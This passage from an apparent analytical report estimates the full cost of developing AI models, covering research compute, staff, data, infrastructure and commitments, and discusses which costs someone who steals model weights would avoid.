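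The OPT-175B figure comes from a footnote about carbon emissions. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the total was roughly twice their main estimate when they included downtime, smaller baseline models and ablations (runs that remove one component to test whether it matters). The multiple for cost was probably higher. The eight smaller models have about 120 billion weights in total, and the largest has 175 billion. If Meta trained all the models on the same number of tokens, the smaller ones took about 69% as much computing as the largest. Paying for idle chips would add 70% to 90% of the productive cost of the main run. Together, these would bring the multiple to about 2.5 before any ablations.

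OPT-175B is also a poor guide to what a new recipe costs. Its developers mostly copied GPT-3's published design and settings, partly to reduce the risk of instability, so OpenAI had already done many of the experiments they would otherwise have needed. Meta wrote in its announcement of the model, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, that experimentation can in some cases be "an order of magnitude more resource-intensive than training the final model".

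### OpenAI's research compute in 2024

Epoch AI later estimated the multiple for a frontier developer from its reported spending. OpenAI rented nearly all of its computing in 2024, so its payments to cloud companies covered almost all the computing it used. According to press reports, it spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on serving its models. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the cost over two years, making the full amount for 2024 $2 billion. It isn't known how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI added the $3 billion and $2 billion to get $5 billion of research compute.

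It then estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 cost about $500 million, a tenth of the total. The other $4.5 billion went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI didn't release.

The estimate has a wide margin of error. If OpenAI was spreading its research costs over four years, research compute was $7 billion and the final runs' share was about 7%. The cost of GPT-4.5 is a larger source of uncertainty, because it makes up most of the $500 million. Its 80% range is $205 million to $750 million. With everything else unchanged, that range would put the final runs' share between 6% and 17%, and research compute at between 6 and 16 times their cost. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so they include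 a projection for the last quarter of that year.

Even so, it's hard to bring the multiple down into the older range. If GPT-4.5 cost $750 million and research compute cost only $4 billion, the multiple would still be about 4.7.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed what they had spent on research compute. Denain and Wu compared this spending with estimates they had made of what the companies' final training runs cost. They matched the spending in each period to the models released in a period shifted one quarter later, because a developer pays for a model's research before releasing the model.

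| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share in final runs | Implied multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

The figures for the companies' research compute are more certain than those for OpenAI because they come from stock-exchange filings. The cost of the final runs is still an outside estimate. Denain and Wu converted each model's FLOP into dollars 50,000 times, drawing the utilization and the chip price at random from plausible ranges. Each time, they used the same values for every model, reasoning that these values reflect market conditions. So an error in the price raises or lowers every model's cost together and doesn't average out.

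MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu had little information about its training and estimated that it cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, and raises the multiple to about 8. That share is somewhat too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo, so MiniMax's true multiple is probably between 4 and 8.

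Z.ai's filings include only what the company paid others for research computing, not the cost of hardware it owned. Including that hardware would lower the share in final runs and raise the multiple. Denain and Wu also left out models that the companies sold to customers but did not release publicly. Including those models would have the opposite effect, but Denain and Wu expected it to be small.

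Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, but how much less is also uncertain. The main text of Denain and Wu's article assumes a utilization of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, while the appendix gives 1% to 10%. At the geometric midpoints, the lower range makes the same training about three times as expensive, which could matter for models that use a lot of reinforcement learning. The article appeared in an Epoch AI newsletter for more informal work, and Denain and Wu present its conclusions as their own views.

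*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports measured GPU-hours for one project, which avoids guesses about utilization and price. Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours behind a group of language models, or 82.2%. The total was 5.6 times the hours not spent on development, even without counting the computing that generated data. At $2 per GPU-hour, the whole project would cost about $17 million. It was far smaller than OpenAI's, but its multiple is within the range for the three companies.

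### Why the newer multiples are higher

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Cottier and colleagues tried to estimate the computing used to develop one model. The newer company estimates divide everything a developer spent on research by the cost of the final training runs for the models it released, so they also count basic research, work on later models, and models that the developer trained but did not release. If 30% of OpenAI's $5 billion had nothing to do with the models it released in that period, the multiple for those models would be 7.

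Timing has a similar effect when spending is growing. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and, based on projections, $9 billion in 2025. At that growth rate, OpenAI would have been spending about a quarter less six months earlier. If the research behind a typical model happens six months earlier than Denain and Wu assumed, OpenAI's multiple falls from about 10 to between 7 and 8.

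The newer company estimates are also in dollars, whereas most of the older evidence is in FLOP or energy. Chips are busy for most of a final run because engineers prepare carefully for it. During experiments, they are more often idle while researchers fix a bug or wait for the next job. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training, so the multiple is lower in FLOP than in dollars. Dollars are the better measure for valuing weights because the developer pays for idle chips too.

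The multiple of 5.6 in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) is based on GPU-hours for a particular group of models. An earlier paper with similar accounting, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), found that development had about half the environmental impact of training, a multiple of about 1.5, for models with up to 13 billion active weights. Measured by energy, which is closer to the earlier paper's measure, the 2026 multiple is still 5.2, so the choice of measure doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Two projects can't establish a trend, but the later paper points to one likely cause, the amount of experimentation that post-training requires.

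Denain and Wu also considered whether the multiple depends on how close a developer is to the frontier. A company at the frontier has to find out what works, while one that is behind can learn from publications, rumours and the leading models. If so, OpenAI should have a higher multiple than MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's multiple fits that prediction, but Z.ai's is not far below OpenAI's, and the error in each figure is large enough to hide a real difference or create a false one.

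### Post-training after reasoning models

Until 2024, leaving out post-training made little difference to an estimate of the final run. According to Epoch AI, most language models used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. DeepSeek's V3 used an even smaller share for post-training, under 0.2% of its chip-hours.

Post-training began to use more computing around September 2024 with reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI thinks that, with these methods, tripling post-training improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training, and cost far less because post-training had started so small. DeepSeek added 147,000 chip-hours to make R1, which was nearly 30 times V3's post-training but only 5.5% of V3's pre-training. Epoch AI assumed that post-training for OpenAI's early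 reasoning models used between 1% and 30% as much computing as the base model.

Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a developer starting at 1% of pre-training would reach 100% in eight months. Growth would then have to slow, because any further increase would mean increasing the whole training budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected developers to reach that point within about a year.

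An estimate based on a model's size and training data, at six FLOP per weight per token, covers the pass over the training text but not the answers that the model writes and learns from in reinforcement learning. Adding the missing FLOP would still understate the cost, because writing answers one token at a time leaves much of a chip's capacity unused. At the midpoints of the utilization ranges in Denain and Wu's main text, a FLOP of reinforcement learning takes about 2.3 times as much chip time as a FLOP of pre-training. Post-training that used 10% as many FLOP as pre-training would then add about 23% to the pre-training bill.

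The experiments add far more. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours for pre-training and over 91% for every stage of post-training. An hour of final pre-training therefore came with about two hours of experiments, and an hour of final post-training with at least ten. If these proportions held for other models, the effect of more post-training would look like this:

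| Final post-training, relative to final pre-training | Total research hours per 100 hours of final pre-training | Share that a pre-training estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 330 | 30% |
| 30% | about 650 | 15% |
| 100% | about 1,430 | 7% |

The last row could be much too high, because a large developer may not need ten times as many experiments when its final post-training run grows tenfold, but the direction is more certain than the size. Final-run cost can even fall while research compute rises, as Epoch AI believes happened between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

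Synthetic data makes it harder to decide which computing to count towards a model's cost. If a developer trains a large model mainly to write text for a smaller one, the smaller model's final run may look cheap because much of the computing went into the larger model. Epoch AI raises the question of whether the larger model's training should count towards the smaller one. The answer matters a great deal when estimating the cost of the smaller model alone, but it doesn't change the developer's total research bill.

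### Dividing research between models

The same problem affects most research. An experiment that finds a better way to filter data may help every model the developer trains for years, and many experiments find nothing useful. The accounts seldom show which work was for which model. Even the division between research and serving customers can be hard to check. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic had a computing bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. The company reports what it spent on serving customers, but all its work uses one pool of chips and it doesn't explain how it divides the cost. The split can also change from year to year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's 2025 computing at roughly half research and half serving, with a larger share for research the year before.

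Suppose an outsider does know the total. A developer spends $1 billion on research compute in a year, $400 million in the first half and $600 million in the second. It releases a small model at the end of June, with a final run that cost $20 million, and a flagship at the end of December, with a final run that cost $80 million. Final runs are 10% of the total, as they were for OpenAI. There are at least three ways to assign a cost to each model:

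| Rule | Small model | Flagship | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | $20 million | $80 million | $100 million |
| All research compute since the previous release | $400 million | $600 million | $1 billion |
| Research compute in proportion to final runs | $200 million | $800 million | $1 billion |

Counting only the final run is the easiest method to check, and it avoids charging a model for research that had nothing to do with it. But it also leaves out $900 million spent on experiments, at least some of which must have been necessary to produce the two models.

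Charging each model with everything spent since the previous release counts all the spending, but the result depends on when the developer releases models. If the developer had put out a minor update at the end of November, the flagship would have been charged with only one month of research, or about $100 million. If it had never released the small model, the flagship would have been charged with $1 billion. The flagship's weights would be the same in each case. The rule can also count spending twice. Measuring the flagship from the previous flagship, a year earlier, and the small model from January gives $1 billion and $400 million, which together are more than the developer spent.

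Dividing the total among models in proportion to the computing used in their final training runs avoids the double counting and most of the dependence on dates. But it assumes that a model whose final run used four times as much computing also needed four times as much research. That may be badly wrong if the small model was the first to use a new kind of reinforcement learning and the flagship was a larger version of an old design.

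None of the rules settles how to treat failures. Suppose $150 million of the $1 billion went on a large model that the developer abandoned in March. Both broader rules charge that sum to the two models that survived. This is reasonable for historical cost, since the developer took the risk to get a working model. Replacement cost leaves out unusual costs, so an appraiser would have to decide whether the failure was an accident or one that any competent builder should expect.

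Multiplying a model's final-run cost by 10 is another form of the proportional rule, because it applies the same ratio of research to final training to every model. At about $390 million for its final run, GPT-4.5 would be assigned roughly $3.9 billion of OpenAI's $5 billion. The early reasoning models would be assigned very little, because their final runs added little computing to existing models, even though OpenAI had to develop a new way of training to make them. Multiplying by 10 gives a reasonable estimate of OpenAI's overall spending in 2024, but for a single model the result could be several times too high or too low.

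## What do staff, data and infrastructure add?

The cost of research compute excludes the staff who design experiments, the training data, and the buildings and borrowed money behind the chips. Staff often cost at least as much as the final training run. Outsiders know little about what developers pay for data. Infrastructure adds much less to the cost of one model than recent contracts suggest.

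### Staff costs for four models

Cottier and colleagues estimated labour costs for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They began with the contributors that each developer named when it published the model:

staff cost = contributors × share of working time × yearly pay × years of development

The researchers didn't know how much each contributor had worked on each model. For every model except Gemini Ultra, they assumed a range of 5% to 80% of a full-time job, with a median of 20%. At the median, GPT-4's 284 contributors amount to about 57 full-time staff. For Gemini Ultra, they set the share by type of contributor and used a median of about 1% for 428 of the 941 people.

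Cottier and colleagues took their pay data from two websites, one with figures for Google's software engineers and the other with figures from across the AI industry. Base salaries were around $150,000 a year. Equity, or pay in company shares, ranged from $35,000 to $490,000, and taxes and benefits added 25% to 40% to the base salary. The median total was $330,000. The researchers left out operations staff and data-centre workers.

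At those medians, GPT-4's contributors cost about $19 million a year. If the work took two years, staff would have cost about $37 million, or 29% of the combined cost of staff and the $90 million of hardware used in GPT-4's development. Across the four models, staff made up 29% to 49% of development cost, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. Without equity, the staff share falls to 19% to 33%, although the paper also gives the lower end as 21%.

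Gemini Ultra had the 49% staff share, which Cottier and colleagues expected to be unusually high for a frontier model. Google gets its own chips cheaply, which lowers the hardware cost and so raises the staff share. The staff estimate may also be too high because it relies on a list of 941 contributors, even though 428 of them were counted at about 1% of a job each. The staff share changed little from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost from $4 million to $90 million. Staff costs may therefore grow along with computing costs, but Cottier and colleagues warned against extrapolating from so few models.

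The weakest input is the share of working time that contributors spent on the model, because contributor lists record credit, not hours worked. A median of 5% instead of 20% would lower the estimated staff cost for GPT-4 from $37 million to $9 million, and a median of 80% would raise it to $150 million.

### Should equity count?

A company spends no cash when it pays staff in shares, and a young company's shares are hard to value. Cottier and colleagues thought their pay figures might be particularly unreliable for OpenAI's early years for that reason. Counting share awards also introduces circularity, since an AI developer's shares are valuable largely because investors expect its models to make money. If the models do well, the share price rises and new share awards become more expensive, which raises the apparent cost of making the next model. Because this cost rises with the models' expected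 value, it is poor independent evidence of what they are worth.

Existing owners pay for the shares awarded to staff, because each new share reduces their portion of the company. Staff accept these shares in place of salary, so anyone trying to hire the same people would have to match the whole package. This seems a decisive reason to include the shares in replacement cost, as long as the appraiser uses their value on the day of the award rather than their later value.

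The choice matters more now than it did for GPT-4. Anthropic pays many of its staff in restricted stock units, promises of shares that most recipients earn over four years. The awards also depended on the company's stock-market listing, so by June 2026 its accounts showed no expense for them, even though staff had already done some of the work to earn them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that a listing on 30 June would have added $2.9 billion of expense at once and another $23.7 billion over an average of about 2.1 years.

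Dividing $23.7 billion by 2.1 years gives about $11 billion a year. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, so that is roughly $2 million each, over four times the top of the equity range that Cottier and colleagues used. These figures are rough, because some awards go to people who aren't employees and the expense won't fall evenly across the period. But $11 billion a year is large even compared with the $18.8 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, so Anthropic's staff share depends heavily on whether the equity expense is included.

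### Staff in the 2025 accounts

Company accounts avoid the guesswork about working time. Epoch AI divided the 2025 spending of three developers into categories, using stock-exchange documents for MiniMax and Z.ai and press reports for Anthropic:

| Spending | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, January to September | Z.ai, January to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4,100 million (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
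| Serving customers | $2,700 million (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2,900 million (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | included under staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Total | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |

The staff shares at MiniMax and Z.ai look much lower than those for the four models, mainly because the totals include all the companies' spending, including marketing and serving customers. As a share of staff and research compute alone, staff are 25% at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, just below the 29% to 49% range. These shares slightly overstate research labour because they also count employees such as salespeople and accountants.

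Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs used about 23% of research compute at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. If those proportions hold for the periods in the table, MiniMax spent about 1.5 times as much on staff as on final runs, and Z.ai about three times as much.

Epoch AI's total for Anthropic, based on a December 2025 projection of $4.5 billion in revenue and a $5.2 billion loss, turned out to be too low. The projected loss was before depreciation and may also have left out stock pay, which NDTV Profit puts at $1.2 billion for the year. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* cites the company's prospectus, which lists $12.65 billion of operating expenses, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure. The remaining $5.3 billion, or 42% of the total, is an upper limit on staff costs because it also covers other items such as marketing.

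Reuters also reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $42 billion for 2025, but its operating loss was only about $8 billion. Most of the difference came from changes in the accounting value of liabilities from earlier fundraising, so the net loss doesn't measure the cost of building Anthropic's models.

The staff share of costs may be falling, at least when equity is excluded. Anthropic's headcount rose by about 170% in the year to September 2026, while Financial Express reports that its computing and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were 329% higher than a year earlier. Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote about 90% of contributions to its codebase in September. If models do work that engineers used to do, some labour costs become computing costs, and a staff share from 2023 will be too high for a 2026 model.

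### What developers pay for data

Developers have collected most of their training text from the public web for almost nothing. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, knew of no payment to the people who wrote that text. Some developers do pay publishers and online platforms for licences, and the paper lists several agreements, including those with The Atlantic, Wiley, Reddit and Shutterstock.

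Developers pay contractors to write example answers to difficult questions and to judge which of two responses is better, because post-training needs this material and the web doesn't supply it. Kandpal and Raffel cite rates of about $1 to $50 an hour for data labelling of all kinds, and work that needs a doctor or an experienced programmer presumably costs more.

Lawsuits are a third expense. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by book authors over pirated copies of roughly half a million books. That is over a third of what Epoch AI estimates the company spent on research compute that year. The settlement is a poor guide to the price of the text, because the claim was about how Anthropic had obtained the books. Buying half a million books at $20 each would have cost $10 million. An appraiser estimating replacement cost would leave out most of the settlement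 as an unusual expense that a careful builder could avoid.

The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai put an upper limit on what they paid for data. Unless the companies recorded it as staff cost, it is part of their other spending, which was $86 million for MiniMax and $48 million for Z.ai. By the same calculation as for staff, those sums are about 2.7 and 2.1 times the cost of the companies' final runs. They also cover costs such as rent, marketing and legal fees, so the companies probably spent much less on data. A company that sells mainly to experts in medicine or law might spend a larger share on data.

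Data costs are also hard to assign to a single model. A developer can use the same licensed archive or set of expert answers for every model it trains, for as long as the contract allows. Staff pay and research compute already include most of the cost of cleaning and filtering text, so an estimate that adds this cost separately will count most of it twice.

### What it would cost to pay the writers

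Kandpal and Raffel asked what a training dataset would cost if the developer had to pay people to write it all. They studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and used Cottier and colleagues' method for the cost of training. For the data, they ignored quality and counted words:

data cost = words ÷ (30 words a minute × 60) × $3.85 an hour

The estimate assumes a writing speed of thirty words a minute, which is an ordinary typing speed and leaves no time to think. At that rate, they point out, their own paper would have taken about two hours to write. The assumed wage is the median of the legal minimum wages in 167 countries. These assumptions give a price of about $2.14 per thousand words, or $2.1 billion per trillion.

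Even at that price, the data would cost at least ten times as much as the training for every model studied. The paper puts the usual range at 10 to 1,000 times. GPT-4's data came to 300 times its training cost, or about $12 billion if the training cost was $40 million. The ratio for DeepSeek's V3 was 6,000, well above the usual range. At one word per token, V3's dataset of 14.8 trillion tokens would cost about $32 billion under the formula, while DeepSeek's published training cost was $5.6 million. The low training cost contributes as much to the high ratio as the size of the dataset does.

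Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose assumptions that give low estimates, so that their conclusion would hold under more realistic ones. Their formula values the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560. The publisher spent almost 400 times as much on its fifteenth edition, $32 million excluding printing. The formula does overestimate some costs, because it applies the full rate to copied notices, automatically generated pages and other text that nobody typed. Only a great deal of such text would offset the low wage and impossibly fast writing speed that the formula assumes.

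This may not be a cost at all. Kandpal and Raffel call it a replacement cost, but an appraiser would look for the cheapest way to get an equally useful dataset, and nobody needs to commission trillions of new words when the old ones are still on the web. The people who wrote them mostly did so for other reasons, and training on a page doesn't use it up. Adding the cost of the data across several models would also count many of the same pages more than once.

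They were arguing, though, that developers should pay these writers, and $12 billion is a better measure of how much human work a model draws on than of what anyone would pay to replace it. They discuss the objection that a software engineer who reads a helpful blog post and later gets a raise owes the blogger nothing. They also found that, even at their rates, the data would cost over 10% of annual revenue for eight of the ten companies they examined, and more than all of it for three.

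If courts or legislatures required developers to pay for training text, part of this sum would become a real cost for new models. The amount would depend on what the owners of existing text could negotiate, which isn't closely related to how long the text took to write. Until then, the sum shouldn't be counted in a developer's costs or in the replacement cost of the weights.

### Buildings, networks and interest

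The amortized method already includes the cost of the network that connects the servers. Cottier and colleagues put this at 19% of a cluster's purchase price, based on an estimate for a standard Nvidia design. The estimate rises to 20% for clusters of 4,096 chips or more, because the larger network needs a third layer of switches. Another expert gave them a range of 10% to 20% for clusters of A100s.

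The main costs left out are the building, its power equipment and upkeep, and interest. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre typically costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership. If networks cost as much relative to servers as in Cottier and colleagues' clusters, they would account for another 14%, leaving 26% for the building, power equipment, electricity and upkeep.

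In the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 90 days, the amortized hardware cost was $24 million. If that is 74% of the cost of ownership, the total is about $32 million, including the $2 million of electricity that the method already counts. If Epoch AI's total leaves out interest, 90 days' interest at 10% a year on $300 million of hardware adds another $7 million, which brings the total to about $40 million. Renting the same chips would have cost $43 million.

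The prices in the example are round numbers, so the closeness of the two totals is partly luck. But rental prices already cover most infrastructure costs, so adding those costs to GPT-4's $78 million would count most of them twice. They should be added only to the $40 million estimate, which they would raise by roughly half.

Shareholders expect a return, as lenders do, but a company's accounts record only the lenders' interest as an expense, not the return shareholders expect. CNN Chile reported that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of September 2026 and owed $6.2 billion. Large cloud companies may need to borrow more. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

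### Long purchase commitments

Developers that rent their computing often reserve it years ahead. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030.

Almost none of this committed spending is a cost of any existing model. It will pay for chips that suppliers have not yet delivered, which Anthropic will use to train later models and serve customers. As each part of the capacity arrives, its cost becomes part of the company's yearly computing expense. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, the company's costs include cloud fees, data-centre facilities, equipment leases and energy, so the $7.33 billion for 2025 already covers infrastructure. Adding the commitments to that figure would count the same computing in advance and again on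 delivery.

The contracts affect what a model costs because they affect the price of a chip-hour. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, about half of its computing bill for the quarter. The company said this cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year agreements (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Two developers could therefore use the same number of chip-hours for the same model and pay quite different amounts.

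The lower price comes with a risk. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion through July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can leave its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of its reserved chips, but that loss wouldn't change what anyone else had to spend on an equivalent model.

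### Charging a whole cluster to one model

Charging the full $800 million price of GPT-4's cluster to that one model would imply that the chips were worthless afterwards.

Suppose a developer keeps a $300 million cluster for four years and uses it for 16 consecutive 90-day training runs. Charging the whole cluster to each of the 16 models would put their combined hardware cost at $4.8 billion, though the developer spent $300 million. Real developers also use their clusters for work other than training. In a single week, Anthropic may use the same chips from its shared pool to train one model, test another and answer customers' questions.

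The model should be charged for the share of the cluster's value that it used up, plus the same share of the building and the interest. Staff and data costs need similar treatment, but there is less information for dividing them between models. An engineer's idea, for example, can improve several models at once, whereas a chip-hour is used by only one job.

The table compares these items with the cost of the final run. The rows overlap, so their figures can't be added. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied, the staff figures assume that development used 2.2 times the computing of the final run.

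| Item left out | Size relative to the final run | Strength of the evidence | Cost of this model or of the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and failed runs | 3 to 9 times | Good for company totals, weak for a single model | Mostly shared between models |
| Research staff, without equity | 0.5 to 1.1 times | Weak: four models and guessed working time | This model |
| Research staff, with equity | 0.9 to 2.1 times | Weaker, because share values are also uncertain | This model |
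| All staff at MiniMax and Z.ai | 1.5 to 3 times | Good for pay, weak for the cost of final runs | Company |
| Data that developers pay for | At most 2 to 3 times at MiniMax and Z.ai | Weak: an upper limit only | Mostly company, since models can share data |
| Pay for the writers of the data | 10 to 1,000 times, and 6,000 for V3 | A calculation from dataset size and an assumed wage | Neither, since developers don't pay it |
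| Buildings, power equipment and upkeep | About a quarter of the amortized cost, little or nothing on top of rental prices | Moderate for the industry, weak for one cluster | Company, with a share for this model |
| Interest | 15% to 30% of the amortized cost at rates of 5% to 10%, little or nothing on top of rental prices | Illustration only | Company, with a share for this model |
| Rest of the cluster's purchase price | 11 to 19 times the amortized cost | Fairly good where the number of chips is known | Company |
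| Future purchase commitments | No meaningful ratio | Good: company filings | Company |

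## Which of these costs does a thief avoid?

A developer pays for experiments, staff, data and infrastructure as well as the final training run. A thief who copies the weights pays for none of this, but doesn't necessarily save the full amount, because the thief still can't build the next model, still needs chips to run this one, and may never have planned to train anything.

### What the weights carry

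A thief most clearly avoids the costs of the final run and post-training, since a complete copy of the weights holds the results of both. The thief also benefits from the training data. If the developer paid doctors to write example answers, the stolen model is better at medical questions, even though the thief doesn't have those answers. Mohammadi and colleagues note that a model can accidentally retain some of its training data, especially after fine-tuning on a small dataset, so a thief may recover fragments of it.

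An incomplete copy can save a thief much less. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) measures this with an "excludability ratio", the computing needed to turn stolen pieces into an equivalent model divided by the computing needed to train one from scratch. The paper's defence applies different mathematical transformations to the pieces of a model, so that pieces from different transformations don't fit together. In a test on a Llama model with about one billion weights, a copy made from mismatched pieces was at first no better than random numbers, and repairing it took roughly 60% of the computing of a new run. At that ratio, a thief would save about $40 million on a $100 million run, but the ratio could be quite different for a model hundreds of times larger.

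Experiments and failed runs matter more, since they cost several times as much as the final run. Someone who only wants to use the model doesn't need to repeat them. But a company that wants to go on building models needs to know what the developer learned from them, such as which designs stopped working at a larger size. Although the weights reflect the developer's choices, a thief can infer very few of the reasons for those choices from them.

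*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), calls this knowledge "algorithmic insights". It includes methods for pre-training and post-training, and for running a finished model cheaply. Developers keep it in code, documents, messages and employees' memories. The weights reveal some of it, but the report distinguishes between stealing weights and stealing insights. An adversary can use a frontier model's weights immediately, while an insight can improve several generations of models. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole that method before it was published would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. They would still have needed chips, data and engineers to train those models.

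DeepSeek built R1 on a base model that cost $5.6 million to train. A thief who had that base model and knew the method could have made R1 for $294,000. Without the method, the thief would first have had to work it out, and neither figure includes the cost of that research.

A thief also doesn't get the developer's staff or cluster. Running a model takes far fewer people than creating one, but still takes some skill. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes the low-level programming needed to run the model's new architecture on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. A user who tried older Nvidia chips reported in *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* that vLLM failed because of a memory bug and that a competing program worked. vLLM's developers and this user had public documentation, which a thief might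 not have for a secret model.

A developer may also have built tools around the model. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which found a previously unknown software vulnerability, combines a language model with a code browser and a debugger (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Someone who stole only the model would have to rebuild the tools, though Goemans and colleagues consider such additions cheap compared with pre-training.

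| Cost | To use the stolen model | To build the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Final run and post-training | Avoided | Not avoided, though training can start from the stolen weights |
| Data | Avoided | Mostly not avoided |
| Experiments and failed runs | Avoided | Not avoided, apart from what the weights reveal |
| Research staff | Avoided, except for engineers to run the model | Not avoided |
| Training cluster | Avoided | Not avoided |
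| Chips for running the model | Not avoided | Not avoided |

### Toby Ord on the cost of running a stolen model

Reasoning models give better answers when they use more inference, the computing that runs a trained model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord of Oxford University considered a case where developers stop enlarging their training runs and use 100 times as much inference instead. Stealing the weights would then be worth only "the value of not having to train a GPT-4 level model", a sum that falls as training gets cheaper. The thief would still have to pay for inference, and running the model at anything like the scale on which people use leading models would cost much more than the training they avoided.

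Ord's appendix compares the two amounts of computing:

total computing ≈ *N* × *D* + post-training + *d* × *N* × *I*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of training tokens, *d* the number of answers the model gives and *I* the number of tokens in each answer. Since *N* appears in both the first and last terms, running the model costs more than pre-training when *d* × *I* exceeds *D*. With ten trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, the threshold is ten billion answers. With 100,000 tokens per answer, it is 100 million. The formula leaves out constants. Pre-training needs about three times as much arithmetic per token as generating text, which would triple both thresholds, but chips work less efficiently when generating, which lowers them again.

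DeepSeek reported that it served V3 and R1 on an average of 226.75 eight-chip servers over one day in February 2025 (Pandaily, *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*). At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that day cost about $87,100. After 67 days, a thief serving both models at the same scale would have spent more than their combined final training cost of $5.9 million. The assumed price doesn't affect this result, because both costs are calculated with it.

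Most thieves would use a model much less. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* puts the cost of running DeepSeek's V4 Pro at a fast setting in July 2026 between $1.41 and $5.92 per million tokens, depending on the chips and software. At $2 per million, running costs reach $100 million after 50 trillion tokens:

| Use of the stolen model | Tokens a day | Running cost a day | Time until running costs exceed $100 million | Same, with 100 times the tokens |
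|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 10 million | $20 | about 13,700 years | about 137 years |
| Government agency | 10 billion | $20,000 | about 14 years | 50 days |
| Large public service | 1 trillion | $2 million | 50 days | half a day |

*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is running, warns that a competitor could serve a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost". That is a fair description of the cost of a single answer, or of a small group's total use, but it is wrong for a public service, where trillions of cheap tokens together cost more than the training run.

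Company spending partly supports Ord's conclusion. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving its models in 2024, over three times the estimated cost of its final training runs. Epoch AI inferred from a reported 40% gross margin that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. That would be six or seven times the cost of its final runs if those runs took a tenth of its research compute. But both companies spent more on research compute overall than on serving. Ord's conclusion therefore holds if the theft saves only the cost of the final run, but is weaker if it also saves the cost of the experiments.

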